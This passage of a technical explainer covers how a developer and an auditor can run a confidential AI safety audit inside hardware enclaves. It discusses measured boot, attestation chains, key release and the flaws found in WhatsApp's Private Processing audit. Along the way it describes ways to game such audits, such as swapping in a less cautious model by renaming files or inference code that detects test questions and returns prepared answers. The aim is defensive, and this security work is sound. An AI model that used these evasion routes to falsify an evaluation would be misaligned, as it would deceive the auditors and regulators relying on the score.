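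Newer hardware should make this easier. The TDISP standard lets a virtual machine admit a device into its protected area, so the device can access private memory without a bounce buffer. Blackwell GPUs are designed for TDISP, but the processor, firmware and drivers must support it too. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication in February 2026, while NVIDIA's driver still relied on bounce buffers. In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the support they would need was not yet available on their platform.

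NVIDIA's other approach is to build a larger machine. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, as a single protected area. The rack joins nine times as many GPUs as a Blackwell machine can. NVIDIA also makes the processors, so D and A would presumably depend on one chip maker instead of two. For models too large for one rack, NVIDIA says the rack's network cards can encrypt traffic between GPUs, but encrypting a connection does not by itself bring the machine at the other end into the same attested area.

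### What is on offer in late 2026

Single-GPU audits are easy to arrange. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that H100s were generally available in Google's Confidential Space, a service for parties that want to compute on joint data without showing it to each other or to Google. Google also offered a preview of confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA's release notes list this GPU as supported in a mode with one GPU per virtual machine. The announcement says the RTX PRO 6000 machines use AMD SEV, but doesn't specify whether this means SEV-SNP. A should ask, because NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP for its protection against memory tampering.

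Some developers already sell confidential inference. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere offers it on machines reserved for one customer and plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. A developer that has done this work for its customers has much less left to do for an audit.

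Availability is less certain for the largest models. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October, which lets frontier developers run protected models on dedicated servers belonging to other companies. Mitchell's *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle in July. But a cloud company can own such a rack without renting it out in confidential mode, so D and A should obtain a valid attestation from the rack itself before they plan an audit around it.

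## Fixing and measuring the software that will run

Before the audit, D and A must agree on every byte of the software and work out what measurement the chosen hardware should report for it. They must also make sure the measurement covers everything that could leak a secret or change the score.

### How measured boot works

In a measured boot, each stage of the start-up sequence hashes the next stage before running it and adds the result to a special register. Software can't write whatever it likes there. It can only "extend" the register, using a rule set out in TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project:

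$$r_{\text{new}} = H\big(r_{\text{old}} \parallel H(\text{next stage})\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\parallel$ means joining two values end to end.

For example, an enclave might have three stages: firmware $F$, a kernel $K$ and the audit program $P$. The register starts at zero, and the hardware hashes $F$ because no software runs before it.

$$r_1 = H(0 \parallel H(F)), \qquad r_2 = H(r_1 \parallel H(K)), \qquad r_3 = H(r_2 \parallel H(P))$$

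D and A can calculate $r_3$ in advance from the files they agreed on. If C substitutes a doctored kernel $K'$, the firmware hashes $K'$ before running it, and the register holds a different value $r_2'$. Once $K'$ is running, it can submit a false hash for $P$, but to reach $r_3$ it would need an $x$ such that $H(r_2' \parallel x) = r_3$, which nobody can feasibly find. The final value also depends on the order of the stages.

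A wrong final value doesn't show which stage changed, so machines also log what they measure. UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* explains that the register is used to validate this log. A can replay the logged hashes through the formula and check whether they produce the register's value.

AMD and Intel measure software differently. AMD's security processor hashes the memory pages that hold the virtual machine's initial image into a single "launch digest", according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025). Anything loaded later is covered only if the measured software checks it against a hash it already holds. Intel TDX has one register for the initial contents and four more that software can extend while the machine runs, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

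### What a correct measurement can miss

Suppose $P$ has a launch option for debugging that writes every question to a log file. The hash of $P$ is the same with the option on or off, so A could check the measurement properly and still have its questions leaked. Gloria Z thinks gaps like this are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, and says a measurement has to cover feature flags, environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) and launch arguments, among other things.

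An audit needs to measure even more than a private chat service does. The system prompt, the sampling randomness and any filter on replies don't threaten anyone's secrets, but they can change how often the model refuses a request. If D can alter them without changing the measurement, the score is of little use.

The weights need a separate hash because D normally loads them after the machine has started. If $P$ hashes 16-bit weights before compressing them to 4 bits, the hash identifies the original model rather than the compressed one that produces the answers. Different compression settings would then give different models with the same hash. D and A can avoid this by hashing the compressed file, or by also measuring the conversion code and its settings.

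A hash can also leave out how the weights are arranged. D might hash them as a plain list to avoid revealing the architecture, but the numbers 1 to 6, for example, can form two rows of three or three rows of two, and a model would compute different results with each.

### What the WhatsApp audit found

The best public evidence of how often such gaps occur comes from WhatsApp. Meta's Private Processing system summarises users' messages with a language model inside AMD confidential virtual machines and H100 GPUs, so that Meta's staff can't read them. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for flaws before the launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, found in twelve engineer-weeks with full access to the source code. Meta fully fixed 16, including six of the high-severity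 ones, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed.

One serious flaw involved an unmeasured disk image of configuration files that the host machine gave to the virtual machine at start-up. One of these files set environment variables for a service. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library first. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have used it to load a malicious library hidden on the same disk, disguised as a file of transparency proofs. The library would have run with full privileges while the attestation stayed valid. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters and no slashes, which prevents anyone from entering a file path. An audit enclave should go further and put its settings in the measured image, since D and A know them all beforehand.

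Another serious flaw involved the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs that the kernel runs during start-up. The hypervisor supplied these tables, and AMD's launch digest didn't include them. Hess and colleagues wrote a table for a fake device and confirmed that it wrote a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. Meta replaced its bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, which is now part of the launch digest. With Intel TDX, the guest firmware can measure such inputs itself, according to notes in the QEMU code repository. D and A should therefore list everything C's hypervisor hands to the virtual machine, including data that appears only to describe hardware.

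The way Meta hashed its weights and prompts had a weakness too. The method sorted the files by name, hashed each one, and hashed the results together, but left out the names. In an audit, D could exploit this by registering a folder with two files:

- `a_model`, a cautious model
- `b_unused`, a less cautious one that the program ignores

D then renames them `a_unused` and `b_model`. The contents are still in the same order, so the hash is unchanged, but the program now loads the less cautious model. Hess and colleagues rated the problem as low severity and recommended hashing a single archive that preserves the names. Meta didn't adopt this, arguing that these files can't make the virtual machine run unmeasured code. That may be reasonable for a messaging service, but in an audit, swapping the model is enough to falsify the result, even if no malicious code runs.

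A should also insist that the weights be in a format that holds only data, such as safetensors, because A never sees the weights file and can't search it for hidden code. Meta originally stored the weights as Python "pickle" files, which can contain code that runs on loading, but has since switched to serving software that doesn't accept them.

Several other findings concerned checks that existed but didn't do their job.

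| Weakness | What an insider could have done | Meta's fix | Precaution for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service started even when the check on weights and prompts failed | Load altered files | The service no longer starts | Load a wrong model on purpose and confirm that the enclave stops |
| The virtual machine switched on the GPU's confidential mode but didn't verify the GPU's attestation | Insert a fake GPU that records the data | The virtual machine checks the GPU first | Include this check in the measured software |
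| WhatsApp accepted software registered in any of Meta's transparency logs, including unmonitored test logs | Register malicious software where nobody would look | WhatsApp accepts only trusted logs | Agree on the exact log beforehand |
| Log entries never expired | Run an old version with a known flaw | Entries for virtual machines expire after three weeks | Give every approved measurement an end date |

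The remaining serious findings were about the freshness of attestations, firmware versions, which processors to trust, and the difficulty of rebuilding Meta's software from source.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concludes that negative testing, where engineers deliberately supply bad inputs, would have caught many of the flaws. The company sells security reviews and has a reason to stress the need for them, but its testers did carry out the memory write and saw the service start after a failed check. Meta has far more security staff than most auditors, so if its engineers missed these flaws, a small team building an audit enclave will probably miss some too. D and A should rehearse with dummy weights and questions, changing one setting or file at a time to see whether the enclave refuses to continue or at least reports a different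 measurement.

### Connecting the hash to source code

Even a complete measurement only identifies a binary, the machine code that a compiler produces. An auditor can review source code but can hardly review a binary of any size, so somebody has to show that the measured binary was compiled from the reviewed source code.

WhatsApp's bootloader checks the files it loads against 32-byte hashes, and a Meta developer compiled that bootloader by hand. Hess and colleagues point out that the developer could have changed it to compare only the first four bytes. The altered bootloader would have passed every normal test, and its hash would have entered the transparency log as an approved release. But an attacker would have needed only about $2^{32}$, or four billion, attempts to find a malicious file that matched the four bytes, which an ordinary computer can manage. Matching all 32 bytes would take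 about $2^{256}$ attempts. Meta now builds its binaries automatically from recorded source code or checks them against recorded hashes, but outsiders still can't fully rebuild its images.

With a *reproducible build*, the same source code always produces exactly the same binary. A can compile the source on its own computer and compare hashes, without trusting D or any special hardware. Making a build reproducible is laborious, because compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps and folder paths and put files in arbitrary order. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Debian project took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of Debian packages that couldn't be reproduced fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release.

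Hugenroth and colleagues propose compiling the software inside an enclave instead:

1. A fresh enclave starts from a public image, which includes the compiler and a small supervising program.
2. The supervisor opens a sandbox, a restricted area inside the enclave, and the sandbox downloads the source code.
3. The sandbox reports a hash of the source. The supervisor accepts this hash only once, before any of the downloaded code runs.
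4. The sandbox compiles the code and reports a hash of the binary.
5. The hardware signs a statement that contains the image's measurement and both hashes, and the operator publishes it in a transparency log.

The sandbox is necessary because build scripts can run arbitrary code. Without it, a malicious script could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of a harmless program. The prototype, which runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, compiled the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler without changes to their source. It added 42 seconds at the start and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox. This delay matters little for software that D and A compile once.

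The drawback is that A has to trust the chip maker for the build as well as for the audit. If the build is also reproducible, D can repeat it in enclaves from several chip makers. If the binaries are identical, A is safe as long as at least one of those makers is honest. The enclave's starting image needs a reproducible build in any case, because otherwise nobody could tell where the first compiler came from.

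A smaller system image makes all of this easier. Gloria Z recommends including only the kernel, the program that starts other programs, and the application, with no remote login, command line or package manager. WhatsApp's image was a custom version of CentOS Linux with public and Meta-made packages. An audit program needs much less, but it still needs a GPU driver.

A transparency log then prevents D from showing A one version of the software and running another. Its entries form a tree of hashes, so anyone can check that an entry is present and that nobody has rewritten an earlier one. WhatsApp's log, which Cloudflare runs, did not allow the second check when Hess and colleagues reviewed it. They suggested hashing each new entry together with the previous state of the log, which is essentially the formula measured boot uses. Meta replied that cheating would require it to collude with Cloudflare,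 and promised a stronger design later. If somebody finds a flaw in a compiler or library after the audit, readers can also use the log to look up which results depended on it.

### When the developer will not publish its inference code

Everything so far assumes that A may read the source, which D may refuse if its inference code is a trade secret.

The simplest solution is for D to run its model on public software. For example, Meta moved its summarising model to vLLM, an open-source program. D then has to protect only the weights and perhaps some settings. This won't work if the model needs unpublished code, and D may object that the public software gives slightly different answers from its product.

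D can also show the code to a reviewer both sides trust, under a non-disclosure agreement. The reviewer signs a statement about one exact version of the source, identified by its hash. An attestable build ties that hash to the binary, and the enclave's measurement ties the binary to the audit. A can check each link without reading D's code. Hugenroth and colleagues say their method supports closed source, although their basic design doesn't aim to keep the source secret and would need adapting. A still has to trust the reviewer's competence, and each new version of the code needs a new review.

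If D refuses even that, the agreed program can confine D's code to a container, a restricted compartment without network access, and A can review the public code around it. Hess and colleagues warn, in comments on a similar plan at Meta, that code which breaks out of its container could make the virtual machine report false measurements. A container also doesn't show that D's code runs the model honestly, since the code could detect test questions and return prepared answers. Confinement is therefore a reasonable defence against leaks, but it is a poor basis for trusting a score unless D and A also find a way to review each other's private code without taking copies away.

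### After the launch

Hugenroth and colleagues point out that on hardware such as AMD SEV-SNP and Nitro, the attestation guarantees stop at boot. If $P$ has a bug in the code that reads the question file, a malformed file could take control of $P$ and make it print D's weights, and the measurement would still match the one D approved.

Some designs also record what happens after the launch. Tinfoil, which sells private AI inference, includes a small program in the measured image that runs first. According to Gloria Z, this program enforces a configuration file that the measurement also covers, collects the GPU's attestation and adds the outcome to the signed report. On Intel's chips, $P$ could likewise extend one of the four later registers with the hash of the weights. This gives A a fuller record of what loaded, but no record of what the software did afterwards.

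Control-flow attestation tries to record that too. A tracer records each jump the program makes between pieces of code, and a verifier compares the trace with a map of the jumps the program is supposed to make. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends this from CPUs to GPUs. It cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that overflows a memory buffer on a GPU and redirects the program to code the attacker chooses. Checking the program when it loads can't detect this, because the attack doesn't alter the program.

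Tracing every GPU thread would produce far too much data, so WarpGuard records one trace for each group of 32 threads, which normally execute the same instruction together. It also checks which GPU program the processor launches at each point and with how many threads. Otherwise an attacker could swap one legitimate program for another, and each would look normal by itself. In tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, WarpGuard detected the attack by Guo and colleagues. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe its overhead in these tests, which included eight AI inference workloads, as moderate.

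This is far from a confidential audit of a large model. WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the GPU drivers and NVIDIA's CUDA software, which make up much of what an attacker inside the virtual machine would try to control. It also tracks the path of the code and not the data, so somebody who changed the weights in memory could change the model's answers without changing any jump. $P$ could hash the weights again after the last question, which would catch a lasting change but not one that the attacker had already reversed. The second hash would also be worthless if the attacker controlled $P$.

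For now, D and A can do more by reducing the attack surface. They can start a fresh enclave for each run, give it no network connection while the questions are in memory, and have $P$ reject any question file that doesn't fit a simple, fixed format.

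## Checking the attestation and releasing the keys

D and A now know which measurement to expect, and C has started a machine that is supposed to match it. D has uploaded its encrypted weights and A its encrypted questions, but neither has released a decryption key. Each first needs evidence that only the agreed program, running on genuine hardware, will receive its key.

### One verification, step by step

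Suppose A goes first.

1. A picks a random number $n$ that it has never used before and sends it to the enclave.
2. The enclave generates a fresh key pair. The private key stays in protected memory, and the public key $pk$ is for A.
3. The enclave computes $H(n \parallel pk)$ and asks the hardware for a report that includes this hash. AMD and Intel both reserve 64 bytes of the report for such data.
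4. The hardware adds the measurement, the firmware version and the debug setting, and signs the whole report.
5. A receives the report, the certificates and $pk$ over C's network, and runs the checks in the table below.
6. If every check passes, A encrypts the key to its question file with $pk$ and sends it. Only the enclave can decrypt it.

D does the same with its own random number and the key to its weights.

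| What A checks | What C could do without this check |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead back to the chip maker's root certificate | Write a report in ordinary software and sign it with an invented key |
| The chip maker has not revoked any of the certificates | Use a signing key that is known to have leaked |
| The signature matches the report | Alter the measurement in a genuine report |
| The firmware is recent enough | Run old firmware and read the enclave through a known flaw |
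| Debugging is off | Run the right program in debug mode and read its memory |
| The measurement is the expected one | Load a program that copies the questions |
| The 64 bytes equal $H(n \parallel pk)$ | Give A a different public key, or replay an old report |

The last check is easy to forget because the others can pass even when this one would fail. C could start the right enclave, pass A's number to it and return the genuine report, but send A a public key of its own. A would then encrypt the question key for C. C could also replay an old report if it had stolen that enclave's private key through a bug. Although each new enclave has a new key pair, C could keep presenting the old enclave's report, and only the random number would show that the report was old.

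Asad and colleagues add that A should keep its own copy of the root certificate, because somebody who controls the network could replace a downloaded copy with a fake. A also has to check the debug setting separately, because AMD's chips record it in a policy field outside the measurement. Newer AMD reports also show whether the processor hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor and whether it finished a start-up check for tampered memory modules, and A can insist on both.

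### The roles in RFC 9334

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has published a common vocabulary for these exchanges. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define the following roles, which fit an audit fairly well:

- The *Attester* produces the evidence. Here it is the enclave.
- The *Verifier* compares the evidence with a set of rules and expected values.
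- The *Relying Party* acts on the Verifier's result. D and A both have this role, since each decides whether to release a key.
- The *Endorser* vouches for the Attester's ability to sign evidence. The chip maker does this with its certificates.
- The *Reference Value Provider* supplies the expected values. D and A do this for their own software, and the chip maker does it for the firmware.
- The *Verifier Owner* and the *Relying Party Owner* set the rules that the Verifier and the Relying Party apply.

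One organisation can have several roles. If A checks the report itself, for example, it is both Verifier and Relying Party.

The document describes two routes for the evidence. In the *passport model*, the enclave sends its report to the Verifier and gets back a signed result, which it shows to D and A and can store for reuse. In the *background-check model*, the enclave sends its report to A, and A forwards it to the Verifier. The background-check model suits an audit better because A keeps the original report, so a regulator can later have someone else check it, and A doesn't have to worry that the enclave is reusing an old result.

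### How much of the software the report covers

Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, distinguish four levels of attestation for confidential virtual machines.

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AL1 | The processor and its security hardware |
| AL2 | The firmware, including microcode and the code that starts the virtual machine |
| AL3 | The kernel of the virtual machine's operating system |
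| AL4 | Everything above the kernel, including system services and applications |

The most basic attestations cover mainly AL1 and AL2, and only as they were at launch. With one of these, A could confirm that C has a genuine chip with acceptable firmware. But the audit program is at AL4, so it could still be copying A's questions without the attestation showing it. Thijsman and colleagues add that cloud companies don't always provide evidence for the whole software stack. A should ask about this before choosing C.

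Even where the evidence exists, A may be unable to calculate every expected value itself. The Greek security company CENSUS tried to do so on Google's cloud, using early-access machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. According to its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), CENSUS engineers computed the value of one of the four later registers from a public Ubuntu image, and it matched exactly. They also reproduced the firmware's measurement with a Google tool, though part of the firmware's source was closed. But they found no way to rebuild Intel's TDX module, the software that enforces the isolation, so they had to rely on the supplier's value for its hash.

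### Intel's quoting chain

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular owner. A chain of certificates lets A start from one key it already trusts, the chip maker's root key, and work down to the key that signed the report.

With Intel TDX, the processor first produces a local report that only the same machine can check. A *quoting enclave*, a small SGX enclave that Intel wrote and that runs outside the virtual machine, turns this report into a "quote" that outsiders can check. It signs the quote with an attestation key. A second Intel enclave vouches for the attestation key with the *provisioning certification key* (PCK), which is specific to the processor, and Intel certifies the PCK. A therefore follows this chain:

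$$\text{Intel root} \rightarrow \text{PCK authority} \rightarrow \text{PCK} \rightarrow \text{attestation key} \rightarrow \text{quote}$$

C runs the quoting enclave on its own machine. It can switch the enclave off, but if SGX works as intended, it can't make the enclave sign a false quote. TDX attestation therefore also depends on the security of SGX, even though D and A may have chosen TDX to avoid SGX. CENSUS rebuilt the quoting enclave from its source code and got the same hash.

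Researchers have extracted the private half of the PCK from servers by physical means, so CENSUS can't be entirely right in describing it as accessible only to Intel. Intel could also certify a false key.

To check the firmware, A downloads Intel's current list of version levels and compares it with the versions in the quote. If a level is out of date, A can read Intel's security advisories to find out why, which helps A decide whether the flaw matters for the audit.

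### AMD's versioned key

AMD's chain is shorter because the security processor signs the report directly:

$$\text{AMD root key} \rightarrow \text{key for the processor family} \rightarrow \text{VCEK} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

The VCEK (*versioned chip endorsement key*) depends on a secret in the individual chip and on the firmware versions. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* why AMD introduced it. Chips with the older SEV technology always signed with the same key, and the firmware version was just a field in the report. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, steal the key, and sign reports with any version number.

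With the VCEK, each version has its own seed. The chip's root seed serves as $s_{255}$, and the others follow by repeated hashing:

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Suppose C's machine runs firmware version 10. When the machine starts, code in the chip's read-only memory hashes the root seed 245 times to get $s_{10}$. The code then locks the root seed and erases the values from $s_{11}$ to $s_{255}$. To simplify, the firmware receives $s_{10}$.

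- To get the seed for version 9, the firmware hashes once more: $s_9 = H(s_{10})$.
- To get the seed for version 11, it would need an $x$ such that $H(x) = s_{10}$, which nobody can feasibly find.

Suppose version 9 has a flaw that version 10 fixes. C reinstalls version 9, breaks in and steals $s_9$. C can then compute $s_8$, $s_7$ and so on, but not $s_{10}$. If C forges a report that gives version 10, A fetches AMD's certificate for that chip at version 10 and finds that the signature doesn't match. If the report gives version 9, the signature is valid but A rejects the version.

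AMD lets newer firmware produce older keys so that a machine can keep signing with its old key after an update, until AMD's certificate service has issued new certificates. Reports therefore list both the running firmware version and the version the signing key corresponds to. A should apply its minimum to the signing key's version, which AMD calls the "reported" version.

The full scheme on AMD's Milan processors has three such chains, one each for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, all with versions from 0 to 255. The seed for the second chain is $H(0\ldots0 \parallel s_{10})$. Without the zeros, the second chain would start from $H(s_{10})$, which is $s_9$, and the seed for an old bootloader would also unlock the next layer of a newer one. For the same reason, the code in read-only memory passes on the padded hash and $s_9$ instead of $s_{10}$. These are enough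 to sign for version 10 and everything below it.

Knowing the finished VCEK signing key for one version doesn't reveal the VCEK for any other, as Asad and colleagues write, but each seed used to derive these keys reveals all the older seeds. The security of all these keys therefore depends on keeping $s_{255}$ secret, and Shen and Qin extracted it from a Milan processor using only software.

### Tying the GPU's report to the processor's

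A GPU has its own certificate chain. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the chain's five certificates lead from NVIDIA's root to a key that the GPU derives from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. Gu and colleagues describe how the verifier checks each certificate's revocation status with NVIDIA, then compares up to 64 hashes in the GPU's report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version.

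If all this succeeds, A knows that a genuine GPU is running the expected firmware, but not where that GPU is. C could keep a properly protected H100 in one machine and attach an unprotected GPU to the virtual machine that will run the audit. When A asks for evidence, C could send the processor's report from the audit's virtual machine and the GPU report from the H100. Both reports would be valid, but D's weights and A's questions would go to the unprotected GPU.

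Giving both devices the same random number doesn't help, because C can forward it to the other machine. A can conclude from the two reports that two genuine devices answered recently, but not that they are connected or that the GPU in the report is the one that will process the data. NVIDIA's design has this gap. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's reports are not bound to a particular virtual machine, and an attacker who had broken the processor's attestation exploited this by "borrowing" a report from another GPU.

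The virtual machine can close the gap as long as its own attestation is sound. Its driver negotiates encryption keys with whichever GPU is attached, so software inside the virtual machine can check that this GPU is the one in the report, and should stop if the check fails. If the processor's measurement covers both the driver and the checking software, A can rely on the check without performing it. CENSUS stresses that the GPU's report doesn't cover the driver, and that a malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange. The measured software also has to control when the GPU may start work, because NVIDIA doesn't mark a GPU as ready automatically after attestation.

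A may also want to see the GPU's result. In CENSUS's test, the virtual machine created a certificate for encrypted connections and put the certificate's hash in the processor's report. The client then requested the GPU's result over a connection that used this certificate, so the result had to come through the virtual machine whose report the client had just checked.

Commercial services combine the two reports differently. With Intel's Trust Authority, the client collects separate evidence from the processor and from up to eight GPUs (Intel, 2026). Intel checks the processor evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and returns both results in a single signed token. Putting both results in one token doesn't show that the devices are connected, so A still has to look at what the measured software checks.

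*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a May draft by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), includes a field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". Secrets should be released only if every component is bound and trusted. The field is optional, so A should treat a missing value as a failure. The draft also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, which would exclude any model that D has to split across several GPUs, so D and A can't rely on this format alone for large models.

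### Who should do the checking

A can check the reports itself or leave this to C or the chip maker. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, also mention services from independent software companies.

C's service is the easiest to use, but it is also the hardest to justify because C is one of the parties the enclave is meant to keep out. If C controls the verifier, it can approve any machine. The problem is worse when C and D are the same company, as they effectively were in the Google DeepMind pilot, because A would be relying on the company being tested to confirm that the test was secure.

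The chip maker's service is easier to justify, because A already trusts Intel or AMD to certify the right keys. But as CENSUS points out, the service adds something else to trust, because an attacker who broke into it could issue false approvals without stealing any chip's key. A would still have to check the signature on the result, its own random number and the measurement, so the service saves less work than it might seem to. Intel also warns that if NVIDIA's service is slow, the random number may expire before the token arrives.

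CENSUS also checked Intel's quotes itself, using open-source software, along with certificates, revocation lists and version data from Intel's public servers. This takes more effort but removes the need to trust anyone else's verdict, though it still depends on data from the chip maker. According to Intel, the GPU verifier gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA even when it runs locally.

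For an audit, D and A should each run their own verifier and use the chip maker's service as a second check. If they shared one verifier, whoever ran it could approve a machine that exposed the other side's secret. Running separate verifiers adds little work because an audit needs only a few verifications, though it might be burdensome for a company with thousands of customers.

### Releasing the keys

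D's weights may take up a terabyte, so it makes sense for D to upload them encrypted days before the audit and hold back only the key, which is a few dozen bytes. A *key broker* is a program that stores the key, checks the attestation and releases the key if the attestation passes. NVIDIA documents one called Trustee, which the secret's owner has to run in an environment that owner trusts. D's broker should therefore run on D's premises and A's on A's, not on C's machine. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the hash of the virtual machine's image to be on the list of reference values before any production key is released.

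It doesn't matter much which side releases its key first. If D releases the key to the weights and A then backs out, the enclave holds a model but no questions, and D has lost only time. Each release works for only one launch, because the enclave's private key disappears when the enclave stops. D can't repeat the test later with a better-behaved model without A's knowledge, since A's broker would have to release the question key again. D could still try several models in one session if the agreed program allows it, so A should make sure the program doesn't.

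In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE published an open standard for this step, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes nearly the same sequence as the one above, except that the GPU must supply an attestation only if the developer requires it.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also uses synthetic root certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of the GPU. It can help find mistakes in the protocol's logic, but it can't show D whether C's machine is secure. Before trusting a broker with real weights, D should run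 it against the actual hardware and check that it withholds the key every time it receives bad evidence, such as an old random number, a report with debugging on or a GPU report from another machine.

A broker that passes all these tests can still accept an attestation forged with a stolen signing key. Pogorelec points out that a signature from a stolen key looks exactly like a legitimate one. Anyone who extracts the signing key from a single chip that D and A accept could get both brokers to send their keys to an unprotected computer.

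## Running the audit: protocols and pilots

Once D and A have released their keys, the enclave holds readable copies of the model and the test, and neither side can watch the program run. They therefore have to agree beforehand on what the program will do, what it will sign at the end and who will receive the output. Researchers have published several designs for such audits, and AI companies and government institutes have begun to try them.

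### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl and colleagues divide the work between separate enclaves. The first is optional and prepares the model, in case D's full model $M$ doesn't fit in the enclave that will run the test. D can *quantise* the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. If D did this on its own computer, A would have only D's word that the smaller model $M_q$ came from $M$, so an enclave does it instead:

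1. A fresh enclave starts from a public image, generates a key pair and publishes an attestation that contains the public key.
2. D checks the attestation, encrypts $M$ for the enclave and uploads it.
3. The enclave decrypts $M$, quantises it to $M_q$ and hashes both versions.
4. The enclave encrypts $M_q$ and returns it to D.
5. The enclave publishes a signed statement, $A_{M \to M_q}$, that contains both hashes, and shuts down.

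A second enclave then runs the audit:

1. The enclave starts and publishes an attestation with a new public key.
2. D checks it and uploads the encrypted $M_q$. A does the same with its audit code $AC$ and audit data $AD$.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, creates a sandbox and runs $AC$ on $M_q$ inside it, using the questions in $AD$.
4. $AC$ outputs a single aggregated result $R$, such as a refusal rate of 95%.
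5. The enclave publishes $R$ with a signed statement, $A_{M_q,\,AC,\,AD \to R}$, that binds the hashes of the model and the audit to the result. Then it shuts down.

A regulator who reads the statement in the transparency log learns the hashes of the model and the test, and that the model scored 95%. A third stage of the protocol lets customers check later that they are using the audited model.

As in an attestable build, the sandbox keeps uploaded code away from the program that computes the hashes and signs the result. If public software runs the model, D uploads only weights, so the sandbox matters less.

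Schnabl and colleagues say they leave out details a real system would need, such as protection against replayed messages. In their text, the final statement binds $R$, but the signing call in their pseudocode lists only the hashes of the model and the audit. If somebody implemented the pseudocode literally, C could change a result of 95% to 99% on its way out without invalidating the signature. The pseudocode also takes the hashes after the test has run. It would be safer to take them before any uploaded code starts, as Hugenroth and colleagues do in their attestable builds.

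Another gap is that the prototype skipped any question too long for the model's context window. The score leaves out these questions, even though the hash of $AD$ includes them. $R$ should therefore include how many questions were asked, how many were skipped and how many got unreadable answers.

D and A can also repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and let readers choose which attestation to trust. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this increases the risk of a leak. If the two parties use an Intel machine and an AMD machine, an attacker has to break both to forge a matching pair of results, but can steal the weights and the questions by breaking either one. Repeating the audit therefore makes sense only if D and A fear a false score more than a leak.

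### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues tested their Nitro prototype, which ran Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, XSum of news articles to summarize, and ToxicChat of messages from real users, including some attempts to provoke harmful replies. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tests on three unprotected machines.

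| | Nitro enclave, 4 cores | Unprotected, 4 cores | Unprotected, 8 cores | Unprotected L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
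| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Suppose A has 10,000 questions and each takes about 500 tokens, or five million in total. In the enclave, the audit would take

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{1.84} \approx 2.7 \text{ million seconds} \approx 31 \text{ days}$$

and cost 50 × $5.80 = $290. The unprotected GPU would finish in about seven hours for $6. The price is still bearable, but a month is a long time when a developer wants to release a model.

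The paper says the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. That figure matches the unprotected four-core machine in the paper's table ($2.61 divided by $0.12). The enclave's cost in the same table works out to about 48 times that of GPU inference.

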